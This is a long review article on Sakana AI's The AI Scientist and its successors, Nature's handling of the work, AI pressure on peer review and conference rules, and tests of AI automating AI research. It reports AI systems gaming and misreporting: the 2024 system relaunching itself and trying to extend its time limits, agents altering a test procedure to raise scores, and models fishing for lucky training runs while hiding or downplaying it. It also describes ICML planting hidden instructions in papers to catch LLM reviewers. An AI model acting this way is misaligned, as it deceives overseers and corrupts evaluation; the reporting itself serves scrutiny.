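In the August 2024 preprint, the team called the system "the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery". They also wrote that it could produce papers that their own Automated Reviewer rated good enough for a top machine-learning conference. The evidence came from 12 runs, one for each combination of four language models and three topics (diffusion models, small language models and grokking).

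Each run started with 51 or 52 ideas. Of the 616 ideas in total, 290 (47%) became papers. The table shows how many papers each model completed and the average scores they received.

| Model | Papers from 154 ideas | Diffusion models | Language models | Grokking | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 3.82 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 3.70 | 3.25 | 2.92 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 90 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 5 |
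| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 3 |

A 6 means "weak accept", and human reviewers give the average accepted NeurIPS paper about that score. Only one of the 12 runs, Claude's on diffusion models, produced any paper with a 6, so the claim about a top conference depended on a few papers from that run. The team showcased ten other papers, which scored between 3 and 5 and averaged 4.2.

The showcased papers varied in quality. One compared ways of setting a network's starting weights and found that two led to grokking much sooner than the usual default. The team considered this basic but interesting. Another used a simple trial-and-error algorithm to adjust the learning rate during training. The team thought this was the wrong tool, although it worked. A third tried to connect grokking with compression, but measured compression only by counting the larger weights, and included an invented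 plot.

The team looked most closely at the paper on two-branch diffusion models. Besides errors in its code and interpretation, the paper contained labels such as "Run 2" from the system's logs and reported every intermediate experiment, though researchers normally leave these out. The team compared the system to "an early-stage ML researcher" who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works. This description is fair to the paper and much more modest than the one in the abstract.

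They also imagined whole conferences run by AI, with AI authors, reviewers and area chairs, but they did not expect the role of human scientists to shrink.

### A new reviewer and lower scores

For the Nature article, the team replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini as the Automated Reviewer. The average scores in the supplement appear to cover the same 2024 runs, and are lower than GPT-4o's for every model and topic. The average for Claude's papers fell from 4.05 to 2.89 on language models and from 3.82 to 2.97 on diffusion models, but hardly changed on grokking. The highest score for any paper fell from 6 to 5, so none still had a "weak accept".

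If these are the same papers, changing the reviewer moved several averages by about a point, roughly as much as a year of newer language models raised them. Scores in the preprint are therefore not directly comparable with those in the Nature article.

### Three accounts compared

Yamada and colleagues introduced the template-free version, which added tree search and figure checks, and used human reviewers for the first time. In the 2026 Nature paper, Lu and colleagues added a new automated reviewer and tested it on papers from after its training cutoff. They also used newer models to write and criticize code, and reported how the system's results varied with model release date and search size.

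| | August 2024 preprint | April 2025 report | March 2026 Nature article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Template-based | Template-free | Both |
| Model that writes the code | Four models compared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 by default |
| Main evidence of quality | Automated Reviewer's scores | Three workshop submissions | The workshop submissions and new automated scores |
| Best result, as worded in the abstract | Papers that "exceed the acceptance threshold" of a top conference, according to the Automated Reviewer | A "peer-review-accepted workshop paper" | A paper that "passed the first round of peer review" for a workshop |

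The 2025 abstract doesn't mention the workshop's acceptance rate or that people had selected the papers. The Nature abstract includes the 70% acceptance rate, which shows how low the bar was. It also includes a warning that such systems could overload peer review and add noise to the literature. The 2024 abstract has no warning and ends with the prospect of "endless affordable creativity and innovation".

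The authors kept much of their original ambition. In the Nature abstract they still describe "a pipeline for automating the entire scientific process end to end". In 2024 they wrote of "the beginning of a new era", and they end the Nature article with "the dawn of a new era".

### What changed in Nature's peer review

Nature's editors wrote in an editorial on the article that peer review had led the authors to describe more of the system's weaknesses, add ethical considerations and tone down their original statements about automating the whole research process. They said the statements were toned down because people had helped to filter the most promising outputs. The Gambian newspaper The Point reprinted the editorial as *AI scientists are changing research* (2026).

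The change is clearest in the description of the workshop experiment. In 2025 Yamada and colleagues wrote that the system had worked "without any human intervention or editing". They disclosed their "meta-selection" of ideas and manuscripts but did not count it as intervention. The Nature article instead says "without any human modification" and states that the authors "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". The new wording is more accurate, because choosing among papers is an intervention even if nobody edits them.

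The editors compared the article with the 2024 preprint, which came out before the workshop experiment. The team had already disclosed the selection in April 2025, three months before Nature received the manuscript. So the review process seems to have made the account of the selection clearer, but it was not what led the team to disclose it. The editors also understated the selection when they wrote that The AI Scientist "produced three papers", because the team had picked those three from a larger number of complete manuscripts.

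The discussion of risks changed too. In 2024 the team described several incidents in detail. One program kept relaunching itself until someone stepped in, and another saved so many copies of a network that they filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The team also warned that a system with access to an automated biology laboratory might create a dangerous virus. The main text of the Nature article reduces all this to a brief mention of "unethical or dangerous experiments", with a longer discussion in the supplement.

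But the authors also added social risks they had not mentioned in 2024, including inflated research credentials and the loss of scientists' jobs. The warning about job losses is a change from their earlier confidence about the role of human scientists.

Nature published the referees' reports and named three of the referees: Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu. Togelius, a professor at New York University, has also raised concerns in Undark about what AI systems that generate hypotheses and read the literature mean for human researchers, though he was discussing such systems in general.

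### A lukewarm reception

Scientific American described the reception of the Nature article as lukewarm. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the magazine that the approach was "agentic and without any real novelty". Clune, a co-author, conceded that the logic, writing and thinking in the system's papers "didn't all fit together beautifully".

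Liakata has a good case about the components. The coding assistant, the tree search and the literature database all came from other people, and the team described the 2024 system as a synthesis of existing lines of research. The team claims to have been the first to connect all the steps, from the idea to the finished paper. By the time the article appeared, Carl and Zochi had weakened that claim too, although people had helped with parts of their papers.

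Nature's editors gave a different reason for publishing. They acknowledged that the system's own paper had an underwhelming finding, but argued that people need to know how AI research assistants work and where they fail in order to judge their likely effect on science. This is a stronger argument than novelty. The team released its code, its failed submissions and its own criticism of them, and much of what outsiders know about the system comes from that material.

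The authors base their case for the article's importance mostly on the progress they expect. They argue that once a machine-learning method works at all, even with obvious flaws, it often improves greatly within a few years. Clune told UBC Computer Science that further research could lead to "entire scientific communities of AI agents", with each discovery building on earlier ones. He expects that to bring "the next major scientific revolution". The published experiments offer little evidence that the system's discoveries can build on one another, because the team did not have it base new papers on its finished ones.

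Some of the publicity was less careful than the article. Two days after the article appeared, UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) described the system as doing research from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans". The Vector Institute wrote that the paradigm had "shifted in March 2026", whereas the article's abstract refers only to a "potential paradigm shift".

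### The Agentic Scientist

On 15 October 2026 Sakana AI released a successor, The Agentic Scientist, with its code named AI-Scientist-v3. All five authors did the work at Sakana AI, and three of them (Lange, Yamada and Ha) had also worked on the earlier versions.

The template-free version sent requests to a language model and ran the code that came back. The new system gives each step to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which can explore a whole project, edit many files, run commands and respond to errors. A program that Lange and colleagues call the meta-controller runs these agents in parallel and has their work checked at each stage. A project goes through four stages:

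1. A person or a drafting agent prepares a starting program and an evaluation program that scores each new attempt. If agents do this, another agent checks the design, and the software tests that everything runs.
2. Several workers explore different ideas at the same time. In each round, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric (a checklist of conditions the experiment must meet) without being allowed to run anything. A second agent then writes and tests the code. The workers share their conclusions after each round.
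3. The system takes the best program and runs comparisons and ablations on it. Each ablation must isolate a single change.
4. An agent writes the paper, along with a map that links each claim to the files that support it. Another agent compares the text with the results and reports numbers or conclusions that don't match.

The last check matters because the template-free version did not automatically compare the numbers in the text with the saved results. The drafting process also requires separate data for the search and the final evaluation, which makes it harder to select a candidate by its test score.

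A planned experiment is marked complete when it passes every rubric item, but a worker can build on a program that fails some of them. To become the starting point for later work, a program only has to pass the evaluation program's correctness check and score higher than the previous best.

A rubric also covers only what someone thought to include. In one test, the system had to improve the training of a small language model for mathematics. In two of the three runs with an agent called Pi, it also changed the test procedure, for example by having the model answer each question several times and counting the most common answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions had not required a fixed test procedure. Neither the evaluation program nor the rubric caught the change, and the team found it only by checking the programs by hand. Lange and colleagues compare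 the change to the 2024 system's attempts to extend its time limits.

Unlike its predecessors, the new system is not required to search the literature when it forms an idea. Its agents often search the web anyway, but the formal literature search comes only when they write the paper.

### What it found on its own

The Agentic Scientist produced its best autonomous result on Doc-to-LoRA, a method that Lange, Charakorn and others had published earlier in 2026. Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into small adjustments to a language model, so the model can answer questions without the document in its prompt. Long documents have to be split into chunks, and combining the adjustments from all the chunks mixes up the facts. The system found that using the question to choose which chunk's adjustments to apply worked much better. Together with two smaller changes, this raised accuracy to 98.0% on an artificial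 retrieval test, while approaches that ignored the question reached at most 51.7%.

This result is more substantial than the workshop paper's, although the system started with the original paper and code and had a clear score to improve. In another project, the system developed an optimization algorithm that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five of seven simulated control tasks that it had not used during development.

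Lange and colleagues also ran 70 projects on five other tasks with different models and agents. Papers with better experimental results tended to get higher scores from the Automated Reviewer, but the correlation was 0.44, so results accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of coding agent. In a separate test, sharing conclusions between workers sped up the search but made no statistically significant difference to the best final scores.

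### The ALIFE paper and the role of people

The system's one peer-reviewed result came from a development version, which the team used as a research assistant. The paper was about Error Diffusion, a brain-inspired way of training neural networks. Error Diffusion sends one error signal to the whole network instead of using backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change. The team submitted the paper to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk.

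People chose the research direction, the starting method (Error Diffusion) and the benchmarks, and wrote the first rubrics. One rule barred the system from secretly using the standard training procedure that Error Diffusion was meant to replace. Within these limits, the system extended the method from two categories to many, and reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on small photographs. The researchers then moved the best version to simulated control tasks and a game, where the system adapted it further.

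Before submitting the paper, they checked the code, tables, figures and every reference. They added statistical tests and changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two perform on par. They removed citations that did not support the text and added missing ones, including the original work on Error Diffusion, which is now available only on an archived web page.

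Before submission, they inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. After acceptance they inserted another 32.8% and deleted 15.6%, mostly to clarify the science in response to the reviews. Lange and colleagues call the edits before submission "limited" in one place and "thorough" in another. The word counts alone don't show which description is right, because correcting a false claim of superiority takes only a few words but changes the paper's finding.

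In their comparison of the three versions, Lange and colleagues list the ALIFE paper's acceptance in the same column as the workshop result. The achievements differ because people steered and edited the ALIFE paper, but selected the workshop paper without changing its text. The team labelled the workshop result "Workshop Acceptance-Worthy" in its 2025 table. In the new table, the team uses a stronger label, "Conference Workshop Acceptance", although the workshop never made a final decision.

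The move towards human steering is only a partial reversal. The 2024 preprint already included human feedback among its plans, and the team expected the system to make a "great companion" to scientists. The Agentic Scientist can still run by itself. But Lange and colleagues now write that fully autonomous research agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and get stuck on small improvements. They recommend using autonomous runs to screen many directions cheaply, then having people develop and verify the best ones. The team had worked similarly in 2025, but at the time presented the human selection as incidental to the science.

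Lange and colleagues submitted none of the new system's autonomously written papers for peer review. The 2025 workshop paper is still the only one written entirely by a Sakana AI system to score above a venue's acceptance threshold in human review.

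## Effects on scientific publishing, and Nature's call for rules

On the day it published the article, Nature ran an editorial titled "AI scientists are changing research — institutions, funders and publishers must respond". In it, the editors explained why they had published the system's details and what they expect of researchers who use AI.

Some researchers compare AI to the calculator, which freed people from doing arithmetic. In an excerpt on the website Information for Practice, the editors reply that nobody had to worry about a calculator giving a wrong answer. For this reason, Nature does not accept language models as authors and requires researchers to disclose how they used them. When a model contributes to the creative part of a study, Nature also encourages researchers to submit the prompts and the model's responses, as they would a dataset.

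Submitting prompts and responses is voluntary, but it would reveal far more than a disclosure statement. A complete transcript from The AI Scientist would include abandoned experiments and rejected ideas, most of which do not appear in the finished paper.

Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with the help of the AI assistant Copilot, objects that the editorial mostly repeats earlier proposals, including a call for disclosure and human oversight in a 2024 Lancet editorial. He is probably right that little in it was new, since ICLR's 2025 rules already barred language models from being listed as authors. But that is not a reason to reject the proposals, and the problem they address grew quickly during 2026.

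### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

The AI Scientist can produce a paper for between a few dollars and about $140. Reviewing the paper takes several experts a few hours each, whatever its quality.

Submissions to computer science conferences have risen steeply. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference on the mathematics of computation. Its *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as for 2026. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year.

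For its 2026 meeting, ICLR had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Three reviews for each of 60,000 papers would require 180,000 reviews, or about ten from each of those same reviewers.

In explaining its 2027 rules, ICLR notes that machine learning was growing fast before AI tools could do much research, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts runs short of reviewers even without AI. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Among papers that reached full review, ICLR accepted these submissions at about half the rate of the others, although many of them were excellent. The organizers now also see what they call "paper-shaped objects", which AI can generate for people who cannot understand or check the main claims.

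Some authors seem to release papers without reading them through. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten preprints that contain unfinished results. In one, a note under the tables says that all the values are "simulated placeholder results" and should be replaced with real ones. Others have "TBD" or a blank where a number should be. Shah, who also co-wrote the study of hidden faults in The AI Scientist, cautions that these placeholders do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

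The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) reported that one of its editors-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten submissions. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. The journal was already about to reject all ten without review, so they are weak evidence about the average submission.

Good papers also add to the load. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and comparable in quality to papers at major theory conferences is becoming more frequent. STOC's organizers have the same concern. People can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding it or why anyone wanted to solve it, and they make poor conference speakers.

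### Twenty tests at the 5% level

P-hacking means repeating an analysis in different ways until one version gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that version. In many fields, a result counts as significant if its P value is below 0.05, so a method with no real effect still has a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose a system tests 20 useless methods, and the tests are independent. Each has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is

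0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance of at least one false discovery is therefore about 64%, and on average there will be one. If the paper describes only the test that produced it, readers see a P value below 0.05 and have no reason to suspect that there were 19 other tests. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the chance of any false discovery falls to just under 5%. But readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests there were.

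Some researchers ran many analyses and reported only the best result long before language models existed. Automation makes this cheaper, and it can happen without anyone intending it. A researcher who leaves a system running overnight may see only the paper it produces and not know how many analyses it ran. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, someone could also generate 20 papers for $2,800 and submit the one with the best result.

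In tests by Luo and colleagues, The AI Scientist often chose experiments by their test scores, which inflates results in much the same way, but it did not report only the more favorable measure. A full transcript of the kind Nature encourages would show how many experiments the system ran, but an author could still leave out the earlier sessions and submit only the last one.

### Credit for other people's ideas

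Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism study concerned published papers that an AI system had failed to credit. By the autumn of 2026, researchers were also worried about their unpublished ideas. The Chinese news report *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (roughly, "AI starts to jump the gun, and research rules face a new test"; 张, 2026) describes two disputes within five weeks.

The first was over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on a famous problem about them. On 7 September Buckmaster announced their progress and released a paper on a simplified version of the problem. The next day OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the original problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI could have trained its models on what he and his collaborators had typed into its tools. OpenAI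 denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had access to the work before it was public.

Later that month Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system by searching large amounts of DNA data. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude. He had no proof that Anthropic had used any of it. The company said it had not known of earlier work describing the same discovery and had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

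Neither dispute shows that a model took anyone's idea. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model learned an idea from a user or worked it out from published research. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Resolution, thinks the published literature alone is enough for AI to keep reaching answers before scientists do.

The suspicion has changed how some researchers work. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproduction at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces her variable names with generic labels. Samuel Mehr's laboratory at the University of Auckland forbids students from uploading protected information to commercial models. The same concern applies to The AI Scientist, because anyone who gives it an unpublished idea also sends that idea to the companies whose models it runs on.

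In a second editorial, on 16 September, Nature called on AI companies to work with scientists on a transparent way of assigning credit, and on independent checks of their results.

### Hiring, promotion and training

Universities often use publications to decide whom to hire and promote. A long list of papers used to be some evidence of effort and skill, because each one took months of work. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) discusses a PLOS Biology essay in which Ran Blekhman writes that it is now easy to generate a plausible paper without doing any research.

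Counting papers was a poor way to judge researchers even before AI. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) complains that young researchers already split their work into the smallest pieces a conference will accept. He repeats a saying a colleague heard, "Deans can't read but they can count." Recommendation letters are losing value too, since many now seem to be AI-generated.

Fortnow supports a proposal from a group of theoretical computer scientists. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. The test could be a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the work at a blackboard.

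Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few selected papers, and that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three. But only one or two of the jobs she applied for herself used this approach. A limit of three removes the reward for producing papers in bulk. The chalk talk still matters because a committee can't tell from the three papers who did the work.

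The effect on training is harder to measure. Students learn to judge experiments by running bad ones and finding out what went wrong. The AI Scientist's creators needed this kind of knowledge to find the faults in the workshop paper. TMLR's conversations suggest that some authors lack this knowledge, but the conversations cannot show that AI is the reason.

A common reply is that researchers will spend their time on more valuable work. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts a shift "from hands-on execution to high-level orchestration". Scientists would start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight, then adjust the direction. This could save a lot of time for scientists who already know what a sound experiment looks like, but it leaves open how the next generation would learn that. Google DeepMind also develops the kind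 of agent Latysheva describes.

### A narrower range of questions

AI could also make individual researchers more productive while narrowing the range of topics that science as a whole studies. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws researchers to the same well-studied problems.

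The study covers decades of AI use, mostly to analyze data, and provides little evidence about systems that write whole papers. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, in which case AI did not cause all of the threefold difference.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that relying on AI tools could narrow research. They compare the danger to monoculture in farming, where a single crop is efficient to grow but a single disease can destroy it. Researchers could come to prefer the questions and methods that suit AI tools. They could also start treating those tools as neutral, and so lose the benefit of people with different backgrounds checking each other's assumptions. Scientists might then believe they were exploring every possible hypothesis while exploring only those the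 tools can test.

The AI Scientist fits this description in some ways. Different language models often gave it very similar ideas, and it can only study questions that a computer can answer in a short experiment. Undark describes a study in Science Immunology in which chatbots summarized the literature on vaccines accurately but failed to come up with insightful hypotheses.

Automated experiments could also widen research, because a question too unpromising for a student to spend a year on may be worth a few hours of computing. This depends on where the questions come from, however, and Lange and colleagues found that fully autonomous agents explored too narrow a range.

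### AI as a checker

If AI can write papers faster than people can review them, it might also help people check them. Andreas, Van den Broeck and the other ICLR 2027 program chairs offered authors free feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. Their *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (2026) reports how authors at earlier conferences responded. In the pilot at STOC, 94% found the feedback helpful. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of its comments.

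These figures come from authors who chose to answer a survey, and Google staff co-wrote the announcement. Even so, an hour spent repairing a proof is better evidence of useful feedback than a rating. But the tool reads manuscripts, so it would probably have missed the overlapping data in the workshop paper.

TMLR now adds one AI review to the human reviews of every submission. The AI judges only whether the work is sound, leaving people to judge whether the result is of interest. AI reviewers are still unreliable in some ways, but checking claims against evidence is a narrower task than deciding which papers to accept.

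### The rules at ICLR and STOC

For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and made them responsible for whatever it produced. Even research produced entirely by a model needed an accountable human author. Under these rules, The AI Scientist's users could have submitted a paper openly under their own names. They would also have been answerable for its errors, because ICLR treats a substantial falsehood from a language model as the authors' own ethics violation. The workshop paper's statement that its test expressions were "not seen during training" could well have counted as such a violation.

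For 2027, ICLR added limits on submissions, and STOC adopted a stricter set of rules as an experiment.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 | STOC 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on papers | No general limit | 20 per author, and one for new authors without a qualified reviewer among them | 5 per author |
| AI use | Disclose in the paper and on the submission form | Disclose in a mandatory section of the paper | Disclose substantive use |
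| Authors' names during review | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

The STOC call for papers requires every listed author to be human and every submission to be public. The organizers hope that authors will be less likely to submit unfinished drafts if anyone can read them. Making the papers public also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.

The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI-made slides but not an AI-generated presenter, and at least one author must be visible. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

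STOC's organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings.

### The limits of detection

Rules on AI use are hard to enforce because software cannot determine with certainty whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers would flag 500 out of 50,000. ICLR (2025) therefore used detectors only to decide which papers its area chairs should look at. It rejected a paper only when someone found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

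Invented references were the easiest evidence to check. ICLR's software compared each paper's references with several databases and a web search. It flagged some real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined every flagged paper. ICLR rejected 779 submissions without review in 2026 for violations of all kinds, and attributes the high number partly to invented references. This check would probably catch few papers by The AI Scientist, because it takes its references from a database.

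Other organizers have relied more heavily on detectors. For a 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS worked with the detection company Pangram. After testing the software for false positives, the organizers decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a detector classified 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions as more than half AI-written. The NeurIPS and ICLR figures are not directly comparable because the two kinds of paper differ too much.

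ICML's organizers instead hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a language model asked to review one would add telltale signs to its text. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules on AI when reviewing other people's work. This method gives much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate, but it only catches reviewers who give the model the whole paper and do not check the result.

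None of these methods addresses the most serious faults. A person can write up a badly flawed experiment without a language model, and an honest researcher may use one to improve the English in a sound paper.

### Disclosure, limits and accountability

Disclosure takes authors little effort and helps reviewers see where to look more closely. ICLR's mandatory section could also show the field how researchers use AI, which is one reason ICLR gives for requiring it. But the information comes from authors, who have an interest in the outcome. Fortnow expects authors to word these statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once hiring committees start to judge candidates by them.

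Logs are harder to slant in this way, and they contain more of the information needed to check results. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for hidden faults, and it did barely better than chance until it also had the logs and code. A statement that an AI system ran the experiments would not have helped it find the faults. Submitting prompts and responses, which Nature's policy makes voluntary, is therefore more useful for checking results than what the policy requires.

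Submission limits restrict volume directly, without anyone having to judge who wrote what. Their effect so far looks modest, since ICLR's submissions tripled and STOC's doubled despite them, though nobody knows how many more papers would have arrived without a limit. ICLR's general limit affects few people, because fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. Its organizers chose 20 to protect junior members of large research groups, but admit they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many. They also acknowledge that their rule for newcomers gives established researchers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on work they had no part in. Limits apply equally to careful and careless papers, and don't improve the papers that get in.

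Making a person accountable comes closest to addressing the underlying problem. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI system cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and objects to calling such a system a "scientist". Pennock says the people who use one must supervise it carefully, disclose what it did, and answer questions about the research afterwards.

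The placeholder results at ICLR suggest that a name on a paper does not ensure any of this. The preparation and half hour of recording for STOC's video make submitting in bulk less attractive, but an author could still have a language model write the script and then learn it. Live questions are a better test because the author cannot prepare every answer, but they also take the most time. TMLR's editor questioned authors about ten papers, and even a 15-minute conversation about each of ICLR's 60,000 would take 15,000 hours.

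## What the result shows about automating AI research itself

The AI Scientist matters beyond publishing because it does research on machine learning, the field that produced the language models it runs on. If such a system discovered a better way to train language models, a developer could use the method to train a better model, which could then do the next round of research faster or better. The table breaks this argument into steps and shows how far The AI Scientist got with each.

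| Step | What The AI Scientist did |
|---|---|
| An AI system does research on machine learning | It went from an idea to a finished paper, using small experiments |
| The research produces a better method | Its successful workshop paper was about a method that didn't help |
| A developer uses the method to build a better model | It left the models it runs on unchanged |
| The better model does better research | Papers by newer models got higher scores from the Automated Reviewer |

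The AI Scientist completes the research cycle, but its research does not improve the models it runs on. Lu and colleagues switched to newer models as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released them, and there is no sign that those companies used anything from the system's papers. The rising scores suggest only that the system benefits from better models.

Shengran Hu, a co-author of the article, told UBC Computer Science that the system "could improve itself" by using its discoveries to get better at making more. Hu, Lange, Clune and others have tried part of this in a separate project, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects them by their scores on programming tests. The language model stays the same, and only the program around it changes.

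Even a complete loop would not necessarily run faster and faster. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The generations then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, progress in theory becomes infinitely fast within five years. If each improvement is also 25% harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and every generation takes 12 months. Experiments and training runs also need computing time, which better ideas can reduce but not eliminate.

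How close AI is to driving such a loop depends on how well it can write an acceptable paper, find a result that others can use, and speed up a laboratory's progress. An AI system can have one of these abilities without another. The workshop paper scored well although its experiment barely tested the idea, and a system that only writes code could save a laboratory months without producing a paper.

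### Papers that experts would accept

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider blind peer review a weak test of AI research agents, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and a reviewer with a few hours may not find out whether a result is correct. They developed the "shadow evaluation" as an alternative. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result.

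They used two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, computing for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the language model.

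The original authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents handled the engineering well, searching the literature, repairing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of the team's collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine out of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

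The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled ones the authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and argued that what it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

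An agent that drops its ideas this quickly will often get a negative result because it tested the idea poorly, as in the workshop paper.

An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up the money in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

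Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But some faults don't depend on opinion. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

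### Results that others can use

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, improves a language model late in its training by having it learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to develop its own method.

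Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the part of the gain that was within the rules. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Epoch AI estimates that Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, which is effectively no improvement.

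Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in their agents' final papers. This difference may have arisen because Epoch AI's task had a score to raise, which can reward luck as well as good ideas.

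Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble both finding an idea and making a known one work, and the second problem makes their engineering look less reliable than it did in the shadow evaluations.

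This was a hard test because SDPO is a published success. Owen and Bye do not compare the models with what a typical researcher would discover in the same time. They conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but is improving exceptionally fast.

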